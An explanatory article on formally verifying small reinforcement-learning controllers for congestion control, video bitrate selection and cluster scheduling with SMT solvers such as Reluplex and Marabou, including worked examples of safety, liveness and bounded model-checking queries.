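# Formal verification of learned network controllers: the Aurora, Pensieve and DeepRM case studies

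## Three learned controllers and how a solver can question them

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually by computer, to establish that a system meets a stated requirement on every possible input. From 2019 on, a group of researchers based largely at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem applied it to neural networks that make decisions inside computer networks and data centres. Three such controllers recur in this work. Aurora sets the rate at which a computer sends data over the Internet, Pensieve picks the quality of streamed video, and DeepRM decides when waiting jobs start on a shared cluster of machines.

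Each controller replaces rules that experts used to write by hand. Engineers can read those rules and argue about them, but a trained network is a long list of numbers. *Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2016), which introduced DeepRM, concedes that simple rules are often easier to explain and verify.

All three controllers were trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each step t, the program being trained, called the agent, receives a description of its surroundings, the state s_t, takes an action a_t, and then receives a number, the reward r_t. Training adjusts the agent to increase the expected sum of discounted rewards, E[Σ γ^t · r_t], where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The mapping from states to actions is called the policy. In deep reinforcement learning (DRL), the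 policy is a neural network that takes the state as a list of numbers and outputs an action. The designer specifies the reward but not the right action for each state, so the network learns whatever behaviour earned reward in the situations that came up during training. Training has not pushed it towards sensible actions in situations that never came up.

### Aurora

A computer that sends too slowly wastes the link's capacity. If it sends too fast, packets pile up in queues and routers drop them. The sender cannot measure the link directly and only receives acknowledgements from the receiver. TCP CUBIC, the standard method on Linux, cuts its rate after any packet loss, even when congestion didn't cause the loss, such as when a phone switches base stations. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control* (Jay, Rotman and colleagues, 2019) introduced Aurora, a neural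 network trained to control the sending rate better.

Aurora divides time into short intervals and keeps the rate fixed within each. For every interval it computes three statistics:

- the latency gradient, which is the speed at which delay is rising or falling;
- the latency ratio, which is the interval's mean delay divided by the lowest mean delay seen so far on the connection;
- the sending ratio, which is the number of packets sent divided by the number acknowledged.

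On an uncongested link, these three statistics are about 0, 1 and 1. If half the packets are lost, the sending ratio is 2. Jay and colleagues chose relative measures rather than absolute ones, such as delay in milliseconds, so that the policy would carry over from one link to another. The neural network receives the statistics from the last few intervals. In training, a history of two intervals eventually did about as well as a history of ten. The version that researchers later verified used ten intervals, so it had 30 inputs.

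The output is a single number a. If a is zero or positive, the new rate is the old rate times (1 + 0.025·a); if a is negative, it is the old rate divided by (1 − 0.025·a). An output of 1 raises the rate by 2.5 per cent, and an output of 0 leaves it unchanged. The sign of a determines whether the sender speeds up, slows down or holds its rate.

The reward is 10 × throughput − 1000 × latency − 2000 × loss, with throughput in packets per second, latency in seconds and loss as a fraction of the packets sent. A connection that delivers 400 packets per second with a latency of 0.1 seconds and no loss gets a reward of 4,000 − 100 = 3,900. The network trained on this reward has two hidden layers, of 32 and 16 neurons, which apply the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth S-shaped function.

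Jay and colleagues trained Aurora on simulated links with a single sender, bandwidths of 1.2 to 6 megabits per second (Mbps), delays of 50 to 500 milliseconds and random loss of up to 5 per cent. They then tested it well outside those ranges and reported near-full use of the link from 1 to 128 Mbps, but poor results at a delay of 1 millisecond. On a link whose capacity changed every five seconds, Aurora had 4.2 per cent more throughput than Copa, a hand-designed rival, but 16 per cent higher latency. Overall, they claimed that Aurora matched or beat the state of the art. They offered no guarantees about a policy's performance outside its training conditions, though they wrote that such guarantees would be valuable for adoption.

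### Pensieve

Streaming services cut a video into chunks of about four seconds and store each chunk at several bitrates. The player downloads chunks into a buffer ahead of playback. If the buffer runs empty, the picture freezes, which engineers call rebuffering. Before each download, the player chooses a bitrate without knowing how fast the connection will be over the next few seconds. In *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve*, Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh (2017) used a neural network to make that choice.

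Pensieve's network receives the measured throughput and download time for each of the last eight chunks, the size of the next chunk at every available bitrate, the seconds of video in the buffer, the number of chunks left, and the bitrate of the last chunk. The test video came in six bitrates, from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second, so the network takes 25 numbers as input. It outputs a probability for each bitrate.

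The reward measures the viewer's quality of experience (QoE). For a video of N chunks it is

QoE = Σ q(Rₙ) − μ · Σ Tₙ − Σ |q(Rₙ₊₁) − q(Rₙ)|,

where Rₙ is the bitrate of chunk n, q turns a bitrate into perceived quality, Tₙ is the freezing time that the chunk caused, and the last term is a penalty for jumps in quality. In the simplest of the three versions that Mao and colleagues tried, q is the bitrate itself in Mbps and μ is 4.3. One second of freezing then cancels the gain from a chunk at the highest bitrate, or from fourteen chunks at the lowest.

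Mao and colleagues trained Pensieve in a simulator that replayed recorded network conditions and got through 100 hours of video in ten minutes. They reported average QoE 12 to 25 per cent above the best existing method, and within 9.6 to 14.3 per cent of a planner with perfect knowledge of the future. Much of the gain came from less freezing. To keep the task from being trivial, they used only recordings with an average throughput below 6 Mbps and a minimum above 0.2 Mbps. This excluded connections on which the highest bitrate is always right and those too slow for any bitrate. The training data therefore contained few cases in which the right choice would be obvious to a person, which matters for the solver queries that came later.

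### DeepRM

DeepRM schedules jobs on a cluster, which it treats as one pool of processor time and memory. Jobs arrive one after another, each with a known duration and resource demands, and run without interruption once started. Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues gave the network a picture as input. One part shows which units of each resource are already taken over the next 20 time steps. Smaller pictures of the same kind show the demands of the first ten waiting jobs, and a separate strip shows the number of jobs in the backlog behind them, up to 60.

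The network has eleven actions. It can start one of the ten visible jobs or wait. Time advances only when the network waits or picks a job that does not fit, so several jobs can start in the same time step.

The goal is a low average slowdown, where a job's slowdown is the time from its arrival to its completion divided by its duration T. At each time step, the reward is minus the sum of 1/T over all unfinished jobs. For example, a job that needs two steps and finishes six steps after it arrived has a slowdown of 3. It also reduces the reward by ½ in each of those six steps, or 3 in total, so the total reward is minus the sum of the slowdowns.

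In simulation, Mao and colleagues found DeepRM comparable to standard scheduling rules and often better. With jobs arriving at 130 per cent of the cluster's capacity, its average slowdown was 2.81, against 4.59 for the best hand-written rule. Part of the advantage came from a strategy that nobody had programmed. In 23.4 per cent of time steps at 110 per cent load, DeepRM held back a job that would have fitted, almost always a large one, which kept room for small jobs that had not yet arrived. This helps to reduce average slowdown. It also shows that the reward did not enforce a rule that a waiting job must start whenever there is room.

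### The verification query

These papers measured performance over many test runs. A controller with a good average may still do something plainly wrong on some input, and more testing cannot rule this out because there are infinitely many possible inputs. In *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems*, Kazak, Barrett and colleagues (2019) used a solver to check whether such an input exists, a method already used to verify neural networks in other fields.

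A verification query consists of a network N, a condition P on its input and a condition Q on its output. The solver determines whether P(x) and Q(N(x)) both hold for some input x. The user makes Q the negation of the property they want the network to have. If the solver returns SAT ("satisfiable"), it also returns a counterexample, an input x on which the network violates that property. UNSAT means that no input satisfying P violates it.

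A network small enough to work through by hand shows both answers. It has one input x, two hidden neurons and one output y. The hidden neurons apply the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The first neuron computes ReLU(x), the second computes ReLU(−x), and y is their sum. For x = 0.8, y = 0.8 + 0 = 0.8, and for x = −0.8, y = 0 + 0.8 = 0.8.

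Suppose the designer wants y to stay below 2 whenever x lies between −1 and 1. Then P is −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, and Q is y ≥ 2. Each neuron is either active, passing its input through, or inactive, with output 0. That gives four cases:

| First neuron | Second neuron | Possible x | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | 0 to 1 | x, so at most 1 |
| inactive | active | −1 to 0 | −x, so at most 1 |
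| active | active | only 0 | 0 |
| inactive | inactive | only 0 | 0 |

Because y stays below 2 in every case, the answer is UNSAT, and four lines of reasoning have covered every number between −1 and 1. If the designer instead asks that y stay below 0.5, Q becomes y ≥ 0.5. The first case now contains a counterexample, x = 0.5, so the answer is SAT.

The condition P can also be empty. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a claim that a slightly larger network's output is positive for all inputs. The input (1, 1) produces −18, which refutes the claim.

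### Splitting ReLUs into cases

The small network above is the running example of Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) in *Reluplex*. They describe its output as always equal to its input, though by their own equations that holds for x ≥ 0. Reluplex is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which combines a search through logical cases with a procedure for a particular kind of arithmetic, in this case linear. Once the set of active neurons is fixed, the whole network reduces to linear equations and inequalities, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm, can determine whether they have a solution.

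A network with n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ cases to check, which is about a million for 20 neurons and about 280 trillion for 48. Reluplex avoids most of this work by delaying the choice of case for each ReLU. It represents each ReLU by two variables, its input and its output, and temporarily allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function. Suppose the problem is to find an x between 0 and 1 for which y is between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex starts with every variable at 0 and raises y to 0.5. The first neuron's output must then be 0.5, so its input and x must also be 0.5. The second neuron's input becomes −0.5 and its output is already 0, so both neurons now satisfy the ReLU function. Reluplex has found a solution, x = 0.5, without splitting either neuron into cases.

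Reluplex splits a neuron only after it has needed repair several times (five, in the experiments). It then tries one case and goes back to the other if the first leads to a contradiction. It also tracks the range of values each variable can take. If a neuron's input cannot fall below 0 anywhere in the region under study, the neuron is active throughout and needs no split. Katz and colleagues often had to split only about a tenth of the neurons before the ranges settled the rest.

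Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones, each with 300 ReLUs. Checking one requirement on 42 of these networks took 52,080 splits in total and just under eight hours. The worst case for a single network is 2³⁰⁰ splits. They also compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries about the same networks, with a limit of four hours each. Reluplex answered all eight, the commercial optimiser Gurobi answered three, and the SMT solvers Z3 and CVC4 answered none. Reluplex computes with rounded numbers for speed. Katz and colleagues kept the rounding error small and monitored it, but they wrote that this does not guarantee correct answers, so an UNSAT from Reluplex falls slightly short of a mathematical proof.

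The 2019 and 2021 studies of network controllers used Marabou, another SMT-based solver for networks built from straight-line pieces. Recent work still builds on Reluplex, including *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a framework for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition.

Better engineering cannot eliminate the worst case, because the problem is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method for solving any NP-complete problem whose running time grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and such a method for one would yield one for all the others. Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in the proof and closed them.

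The proof uses ReLUs to imitate logic. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then 1 − x computes "not x", and 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) computes "or", since it is 1 if at least one of the three inputs is 1 and 0 if all of them are 0. These parts can be combined into a network that can reach a certain output exactly when a given logical formula has a solution. Deciding whether such a formula has a solution is 3SAT, a classic NP-complete problem. The construction must also restrict the inputs to exactly 0 or 1. The 2017 version failed to do this because it allowed values such as 2ε, where ε is the small tolerance built into it. Sälzer and Lange replaced that part with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which equals 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1.

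They also showed that the problem remains just as hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. But they found that it can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound, because a solver can go through the cases one by one and each case is a linear problem. The difficulty therefore depends far more on the number of ReLUs than on the number of inputs.

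### Why these controllers suited the method

This made small controllers attractive candidates for verification. Eliyahu and colleagues estimated that verification tools in 2021 could handle at most tens of thousands of neurons, and they listed the sizes of thirteen learned systems from the research literature. The largest fixed size was about 1,500 neurons, and the three controllers here were far smaller.

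| Controller | Numbers going in | Possible decisions | Neurons, as listed in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 30 | a rate change, up or down by any amount, or none | 48 |
| Pensieve | 25 | six bitrates | 384 |
| DeepRM | 4,460 | start one of ten jobs, or wait | 20 |

Eliyahu and colleagues attributed the networks' small size to their inputs. A small network is enough for a congestion controller because it receives a few statistics that experts have already worked out, whereas an image-recognition network has to extract meaning from raw pixels.

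DeepRM fits this account less well than the other two because its input is not a short list of numbers. Mao and colleagues reported 20 hidden neurons and 89,451 adjustable parameters, which implies an input picture of 4,460 numbers (4,460 × 20 + 20 parameters for the hidden layer and 20 × 11 + 11 for the output). But together these numbers depict a few simple facts about free resources and waiting jobs, and with 20 hidden neurons the number of cases stays small however large the picture is.

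A second advantage of meaningful inputs is that a person can write down P. For Aurora, "the link is idle" means that all the latency gradients are near 0, all the latency ratios are near 1, and all the sending ratios equal 1. Infinitely many histories, from links of every speed, meet these conditions, and one query covers them all. No one knows how to state "there is a pedestrian in this photograph" as inequalities on pixels, so work on image networks has mostly been limited to checking whether tiny changes to one given picture can change the answer.

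Eliyahu and colleagues examined modified copies of the networks because Marabou could not handle Aurora's hyperbolic tangents, and because Pensieve and DeepRM output probabilities while the method needs a definite choice.

### Safety and liveness

Requirements on a controller come in two kinds. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. For example, a congestion controller must lower its sending rate whenever the recent history shows very high packet loss. A single output that is zero or positive after such a history violates this property. A property that can be violated by a single decision translates directly into a query. In this case, P describes the high-loss history and Q describes the zero or positive output.

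A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Kazak and colleagues give the example of a scheduler that eventually starts every job in its queue. DeepRM tends to hold back large jobs, but this does not violate the property as long as each of them eventually starts. A violation would be an endless run in which a job never starts, such as a loop of states repeating forever. No single decision can prove a violation, because a job that has to wait now may still start at the next step. To find one, a solver must reason about a whole sequence of decisions and how the cluster changes after each.

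## 2019: the first checks, one decision at a time

Kazak and colleagues presented Verily at a workshop in Beijing in August 2019. To their knowledge, it was the first formal verification framework for deep reinforcement learning. Earlier work on verifying neural networks had concentrated on networks that learn from labelled examples, as in image recognition. Verily translates a requirement on a controller into verification queries for the solver Marabou. All the experiments ran on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory.

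Each decision a controller makes affects the situation it faces next, so Kazak and colleagues defined their queries over sequences of states. A state is one complete input to the network, and each state must be able to follow from the one before. In the experiments, however, they used only the shortest sequences, so each check covered a single decision. For DeepRM and Pensieve, they described situations where the right decision is obvious to anyone and checked whether the network could ever make a different one.

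### DeepRM

The test cluster had 10 units of processor (CPU) time and 10 units of memory. A small job needs one unit of each for one time step. A large job needs the whole cluster for 20 time steps, which is as far ahead as DeepRM's picture of the cluster reaches. Kazak and colleagues checked four properties:

| Property | State of the cluster | Waiting jobs | Required decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
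| A1 | CPU and memory both half in use | five small | start one of the five | violated |
| A2 | empty | one large | start it | holds |
| B1 | full | five small | wait | violated |
| B2 | full | five large | wait | violated |

DeepRM's network scores each of its eleven actions. If the highest-scoring action counts as the decision, an input violates B1 when some job scores at least as high as waiting.

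The condition on the input fixed the waiting jobs, their demands and the backlog, and let only the numbers that describe resource use vary, within bounds. This left the solver little to search, and the queries took a few seconds on average.

In A1, all five small jobs fit at once and would finish one step later, so DeepRM gains nothing by waiting. Its learned habit of holding back jobs does not explain the violation. When Mao and colleagues recorded which jobs DeepRM held back at 110 per cent load, about 0.5 per cent were one to three time steps long. The habit would better explain a failure of A2, the one property that holds, because the waiting job there is as large as a job can be.

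Neither kind of job resembles the training jobs that Mao and colleagues describe. Those jobs needed 25 to 50 per cent of one resource and 5 to 10 per cent of the other, and they lasted either 1 to 3 or 10 to 15 time steps. A small job in the queries needs 10 per cent of both resources, and a large one needs all of both for 20 steps. The queries therefore tested how DeepRM treats jobs unlike those it was trained on. A cluster operator would still want DeepRM to handle such jobs sensibly, since real users submit jobs of all sizes.

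In DeepRM's own simulator, the violations of B1 and B2 are less serious than they sound, because picking a job that does not fit has the same effect as waiting. No job starts, time moves on, and the reward is the same, so training gave the network no reason to prefer waiting. On a real cluster, the effect would depend on the software around the network. Kazak and colleagues made a similar point about all their negative results. Their queries covered only the network, but some of the systems they examined include checks that override it when it makes a bad choice.

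They also pointed out that Verily could handle more demanding requirements, such as a rule that jobs must start within a given number of time steps. The state would then have to include the time since a job last started, which is not part of DeepRM's input.

### Input values meant for visualisation

The numbers that describe resource use could vary because DeepRM's input is a picture of the cluster in which each running job has its own colour. Scheduling depends on whether a unit of CPU or memory is free at a given time step, while the exact shade of an occupied unit only helps people tell the jobs apart. Infinitely many inputs therefore describe the same half-used cluster, and Kazak and colleagues let the solver assign any values within the range that matched the situation.

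They found that some of these values lead to a bad decision even when every other input stays the same. Each hidden neuron multiplies a shade by a weight and adds the result to its sum, as it does with any other input. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 0.01 for each of 100 occupied units. If all their shades change from 0.3 to 0.9, the neuron's sum rises by 100 × 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.6. That can be enough to change the decision, even though the same units are occupied.

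Ordinary testing could easily miss this fault, because a tester would change the jobs or the load and leave the colours alone. But it is unclear how often the fault would occur in practice. In DeepRM's pictures, all the units of one job share a colour. Bounding each input separately does not enforce this, so the solver may have found combinations of shades that DeepRM's software would never draw.

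Mao and colleagues had reasons for using pictures. They also tried more compact inputs, which need only three numbers to describe a waiting job that uses two resources, but DeepRM performed worse with them. The researchers did not fully understand why.

### Pensieve

For Pensieve, Kazak and colleagues chose one situation with an excellent connection and another with a very poor one. Here HD means the highest available bitrate and SD the lowest.

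- **Property A:** Only one chunk of the video is left, the buffer is quite full, and all recent chunks were in HD and took less than four seconds each to download. The network should pick HD.
- **Property B:** The buffer holds less than four seconds of video, and all recent chunks were in SD and took more than four seconds each to download. The network should pick SD.

In the situation property A describes, there is no later chunk to save the buffer for. Pensieve's reward function also favours HD. In its simplest version, one more HD chunk earns 4.3 points, while an SD chunk earns 0.3 and loses 4 for the drop in quality, for a total of −3.7. Picking SD is therefore a mistake by the standard the network was trained on, unless the connection collapses just before the end.

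Property B covers the case where the connection is too slow even for SD. A four-second chunk at 300 kilobits per second is 1.2 megabits, so if it takes more than four seconds to download, throughput is below 0.3 Mbps. At 0.25 Mbps, the next SD chunk would take 4.8 seconds. A chunk at the next bitrate up, 750 kilobits per second, would take 12 seconds, and the video would freeze for more than eight of them.

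Most of the encoding was again simple. Kazak and colleagues fixed the last bitrate and the number of remaining chunks, and they put bounds on the buffer. The difficulty lay in the download history. Pensieve's network receives both the throughput and the download time of each recent chunk, and these two numbers depend on each other:

throughput × download time = size of the chunk.

A chunk's size equals its throughput multiplied by its download time, so an HD chunk of 17.2 megabits that arrives in 2 seconds must have come at 8.6 Mbps. Marabou could not express this rule because it accepts only linear constraints, which can multiply a variable by a constant but not by another variable. Without the rule, the solver could return a history in which the same chunk took 3 seconds at 50 Mbps, which would make it 150 megabits. Such a counterexample is spurious because no real connection could produce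 it.

Kazak and colleagues worked around this by fixing the download times. Once a download time is constant, the rule becomes linear, and a range of realistic throughputs can replace it. For each property, they ran 160 queries with different sets of download times and matching throughput ranges. A query took 40 seconds on average, so each property took about 100 minutes.

This approach can find violations but cannot rule them out. With only two possible values for each of the eight download times, there would be 256 combinations, and real download times vary continuously. Even if all 160 queries had returned UNSAT, a violation could still have existed for untested download times. Both properties failed, however, and one counterexample to each is enough to show that.

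In 55 of the counterexamples to property A, the network picked SD, the worst of the six bitrates, when it should have picked HD. A query returns at most one counterexample, so at least a third of the 160 queries revealed this fault. The queries were not a sample of real connections, so this fraction does not measure how often viewers would see the fault.

A likely explanation is that Mao and colleagues trained Pensieve only on recordings that averaged below 6 Mbps and stayed above 0.2 Mbps. Property A applies only when every recent chunk arrives at roughly 4.3 Mbps or more, which leaves a narrow range below the 6 Mbps limit. The range for property B is narrower, between 0.2 and 0.3 Mbps, and the connection would have to stay in it for eight chunks in a row. The network would therefore have seen few examples of either situation in training. Kazak and colleagues stressed that their results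 depend heavily on the training data and the length of training, and they did not claim that a better-trained Pensieve would fail the same checks.

### Custard and the search for a stuck sender

The congestion controller in the 2019 study was Custard, which later became Aurora. Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2018), in *Internet Congestion Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave it a history of ten intervals, with six numbers for each: the sending rate, the rate at which packets reached the receiver, the loss rate, the average latency, the latency gradient and the reward. The network had three hidden layers of 32 neurons. As in Aurora, an output of 0 leaves the sending rate unchanged.

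Custard's neurons use the hyperbolic tangent, which Marabou does not support, so Kazak and colleagues trained a similar network with ReLUs and checked that one. Its rewards were about the same as Custard's, but two networks with the same average reward can still differ on particular inputs. The result therefore holds for the ReLU network and is only indirect evidence about Custard.

They wanted to know whether a sender that has a link to itself can get stuck forever at a rate far below the link's capacity. This is a liveness question, since it concerns an endless run. They reduced it to a search for a single state that leads back to itself, which mathematicians call a fixed point. The state has to meet four conditions:

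1. The sending rate was the same in all ten intervals.
2. The received rate was also constant and equal to the sending rate.
3. No packets were lost, and the latency did not change.
4. The network's output leaves the sending rate unchanged.

Suppose that a sender reaches such a state at 5 Mbps on a link with a capacity of 50 Mbps. Because of condition 4, it sends at 5 Mbps in the next interval too. The link has spare capacity, so every packet arrives, no queue builds up and the latency stays the same. The new interval therefore produces the same six numbers as each of the ten before it. These numbers replace the oldest set in the history, which is identical, so the network receives the same input and gives the same output. The sender stays at 5 Mbps for as long as the link does not change.

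Conditions 1 to 3 also make the query small, because they leave only two quantities to vary independently across the 60 inputs: the common rate, from 0 to a fixed ceiling, and the latency, from 0 to 100 milliseconds. These two determine the reward. The solver returned UNSAT after about a minute, so the network has no such state. Kazak and colleagues then allowed the sending and received rates to differ slightly and again found no counterexample.

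They took the result to imply that the system was correct on this point. It shows that the sender never settles at a constant rate under these conditions, but not that the rate moves in the right direction. The output of a ReLU network varies continuously with its input, so it cannot change sign without passing through 0. If it is never 0 for any combination of rate and latency in the query, it must have the same sign for all of them. The network therefore either speeds up after every steady history or slows down after every one. A controller that always slowed down would pass this check, even though it would be useless. The retrained network's good rewards make it more likely that it speeds up.

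The check also does not cover what happens after the first rate change, because the history is then no longer steady. A sender could alternate forever between two low rates, and a search for a single self-repeating state would not find this. It could also keep cutting its rate on an idle link. Even a search for longer loops would miss this in Custard, because the state includes the sending rate, and a rate that only falls never repeats.

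The 2018 experiments had already produced a failure of this kind, when Custard's throughput dropped sharply on test links with a latency of 40 to 80 milliseconds. Jay and colleagues traced the drop to 2 to 3 milliseconds of latency noise in their test network, which led Custard to reduce its rate. In their simulator, at a latency of 64 milliseconds, the same controller used nearly all of the link's capacity. Condition 3 requires a constant latency, so the check excluded histories with such noise. In 2021, Eliyahu and colleagues did find a case in which Aurora keeps lowering its rate on an idle link.

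Three of the 2019 paper's four authors also worked on that later study, where they concede that the earlier results "boil down to traditional one-shot DNN [deep neural network] verification". The DeepRM and Pensieve queries each concerned one input and one output. The Custard query concerned an endless run, but it also needed only one input and one output because the run was a loop with a single state. Kazak and colleagues wrote queries for longer sequences in 2019 but left running them to future work.

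## 2021: extending the checks to sequences of decisions

Eliyahu and colleagues built whiRL, a set of Python scripts, to check requirements that depend on several decisions in a row. The scripts turn a question about the whole sequence into a single query for Marabou.

The underlying technique is model checking. It describes a system as a set of states, with rules for which can follow which, and searches for a path through the states that breaks a requirement.

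### States, transitions and requirements

A whiRL user supplies the trained network and a description of its surroundings, which has four parts.

The state space S contains every input the network could receive. The user defines S with a lower and an upper bound for each input. The inputs are usually continuous, so S is infinite.

The initial states I are those in which a run may begin. For Aurora, Eliyahu and colleagues allowed every state, because a congestion controller should work from any starting point, for example after traffic moves to a different route or another sender joins the link. A Pensieve run begins with one chunk already downloaded at the second-lowest bitrate, and the older entries in its history are all 0.

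The transition relation T is the hardest part to write. T(x, x′) is true if the system can go from state x to state x′ in one step. The network always produces the same action for the same input, but the environment can change in different ways, so many different states may follow the same x. For example, after Aurora picks a rate, the next delay also depends on what other senders do.

The last part is the requirement. For a safety property, the user writes a condition B(x) that is true of bad states, and for a liveness property, a condition G(x) that is true of good states. Both conditions can refer to the network's output as well as its input.

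A controller small enough to work through by hand has all of these parts. Suppose it measures the delay on a link, scaled so that every reading lies between 0 and 1. Its state is the last two readings (p, q), where q is the newer one. Its network has a single ReLU and computes

N = ReLU(p − q) − 0.1.

The controller raises its sending rate only if N is positive, meaning the delay has just fallen by more than 0.1, and otherwise keeps the rate unchanged. At each step the environment supplies a new reading r and the oldest reading drops out, so the next state is (q, r). Any state may be an initial state, and r may be any number from 0 to 1. The designer wants the controller to raise its rate eventually, so a state is good if N > 0.

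### Searching runs of limited length

Standard algorithms can search a finite set of states in time polynomial in the number of states and transitions, but they cannot search all of S because it is infinite. whiRL therefore uses bounded model checking (BMC), which considers only runs of k states, where the user chooses k. In the formulas below, ∃ means "there exist", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".

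For a safety property, the query is

∃ x₁, …, xₖ : I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ (B(x₁) ∨ … ∨ B(xₖ)).

The formula holds if there is a sequence of k states in which the first is an initial state, each later state can follow from the one before it, and at least one is bad.

A liveness property needs a different ending, because only an endless run can violate it:

∃ x₁, …, xₖ : I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬G(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ) ∧ (xₖ = x₁ ∨ … ∨ xₖ = xₖ₋₁).

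The run again starts in an initial state and follows T, but now none of its states is good and the last state repeats an earlier one. This finite path is enough to establish an endless failure because the loop never ends if the environment keeps responding the same way. The 2019 search for a stuck sender relied on the same reasoning and was the smallest case of this query, with k = 2 and x₂ = x₁. Such a counterexample shows that the environment can keep the controller stuck, though a different response might free it.

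Whether a run can return to an earlier state depends on what the state contains. Pensieve's input includes the number of chunks left in the video. That number falls with every decision, so no state ever comes back, and the liveness query would be UNSAT however badly Pensieve behaved. For such systems, Eliyahu and colleagues introduced a weaker requirement, bounded liveness:

∃ x₁, …, xₖ : I(x₁) ∧ T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬G(xₘ) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ).

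This check searches for a run of k states in which no state from the m-th onwards is good. The run no longer has to form a loop. If m is 1, the controller must reach a good state somewhere in the run. If m is larger, the check ignores the first m − 1 states and requires a good one after them.

A SAT answer to this query is weaker evidence of a fault than a loop is, because the system might reach the good state one step after the run ends. The user has to choose k large enough that taking more than k steps to reach the good state is itself a fault. This is easy for a short video, since k can cover every decision until the end.

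### A loop worked by hand

For the small controller, take the liveness query with k = 2. The two states are x₁ = (p, q) and x₂ = (q, r). The solver has to find readings p, q and r between 0 and 1 that meet three conditions:

- ReLU(p − q) − 0.1 ≤ 0, so x₁ is not good;
- ReLU(q − r) − 0.1 ≤ 0, so x₂ is not good;
- (q, r) = (p, q), so the run returns to where it began.

The third condition forces q = p and r = q, so all three readings are equal. Then p − q and q − r are both 0, so N = −0.1 in both states and neither is good. The answer is SAT, with 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 as one counterexample. If the delay stays at 0.5, the controller never raises its rate.

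With k = 3, the solver can also find loops that pass through two different states. A delay that alternates between 0.50 and 0.55 gives the run (0.50, 0.55), (0.55, 0.50), (0.50, 0.55). The delay never falls by more than 0.05 in one step, so N is −0.1 in the first state and −0.05 in the second.

Suppose the designer replaces the network with N = 0.1 − ReLU(p − q). Its output is positive unless the delay has just fallen by 0.1 or more. In a run without a good state, the delay must now fall by at least 0.1 at every step. No delay reading can repeat in such a run, so the liveness query is UNSAT for every k.

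The bounded query, with m = 1, shows more precisely that the new controller can make at most ten decisions in a row without speeding up. A run of ten states contains eleven readings, which can fall from 1.0 to 0 in steps of 0.1, so the query is SAT at k = 10. A run of eleven states would need a total fall of 1.1, but the readings must stay between 0 and 1, so the query is UNSAT at k = 11.

### Joining k copies of the network

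A Marabou query covers a single network, so to check a sequence of k decisions, whiRL places k copies of the controller's network side by side and treats them as one network with k times as many inputs and outputs. The first copy receives x₁, the second x₂, and so on.

The input condition P then requires x₁ to be an initial state and each later state to follow from the previous one under T. The output condition Q holds if at least one state is bad or, for liveness, if none is good. Because the next state can depend on the previous action, P must also be able to include conditions on outputs, such as "if the first output is positive, the second copy's inputs are larger than the first copy's". Marabou accepts such conditions. With k = 1, there is only one copy, and the query has the same form as the 2019 queries.

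The copies make the problem much harder in the worst case. Together, k copies of a network with n ReLUs have kn ReLUs, so the maximum number of cases rises from 2ⁿ to 2^(kn). For a network of Aurora's size, the 280 trillion cases for one decision become 8 × 10²⁸ for two and 3 × 10¹⁴⁴ for ten. The solver may have to try combinations of cases across copies, because T links each copy to the next and a case that works for one copy may rule out every case for its neighbour. If the copies were independent, it could check them one at a time, and the work would grow only in proportion to k.

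The same links between states can also help the solver. Many controllers receive a sliding window of the last few observations, in which each new entry replaces the oldest. After one decision, nine of the ten intervals in Aurora's window remain, shifted by one place. Ten successive states therefore contain 57 independent numbers rather than 300, because the first state has 30 and each of the nine later ones adds 3. When the solver narrows the range of one of these numbers, it narrows the range in every copy of the network whose window includes it.

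Loops reduce the search further. If Aurora returns to its starting state after two steps, its history must alternate between two sets of statistics (a, b, a, b, ...), so only six numbers are free. A three-step loop repeats three sets (a, b, c, a, b, c, ...) and leaves nine numbers free.

*Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi and colleagues, 2022) applied the same idea to a small wheeled robot and measured how much computation longer runs require. The robot has seven distance sensors spaced 30 degrees apart, and it turns by 30 degrees at a time. After a turn, six of the seven readings move to the neighbouring sensor and one is new. The researchers trained 780 networks of 32 ReLUs each and searched them for loops in which the robot turns on the spot forever. One such loop alternates between left and right turns, which takes two decisions, and another is a full circle,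 which takes twelve.

Queries about a single decision, which concerned collisions, usually took seconds. Two-decision queries took minutes, and twelve-decision queries took a few hours. Only twelve-decision queries exceeded the 12-hour limit. About 29 per cent of them did, or 9.6 per cent of all 4,680 queries, and the networks were smaller than Aurora's. Sliding windows make multi-step checks feasible, but solving time still grows with the number of decisions, k. Eliyahu and colleagues recommend starting with a small k and raising it as time permits.

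### When the model allows too much

The real environment is often too complicated to describe exactly. In that case, Eliyahu and colleagues use an over-approximation, a T that must allow every step that can really happen but may also allow some that cannot. This affects the solver's two answers differently.

An UNSAT answer remains valid, because the model allows every real run of k states and no run of that length it allows violates the property. A SAT answer is less certain, because the counterexample may be spurious, containing a step that the real environment could never take.

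In the small example, the reading r could take any value. Suppose that on the real link the queue drains and the delay halves whenever the controller holds its rate. The loop at 0.5 is then spurious, because the next reading would be 0.25, N would be 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15, and the controller would speed up.

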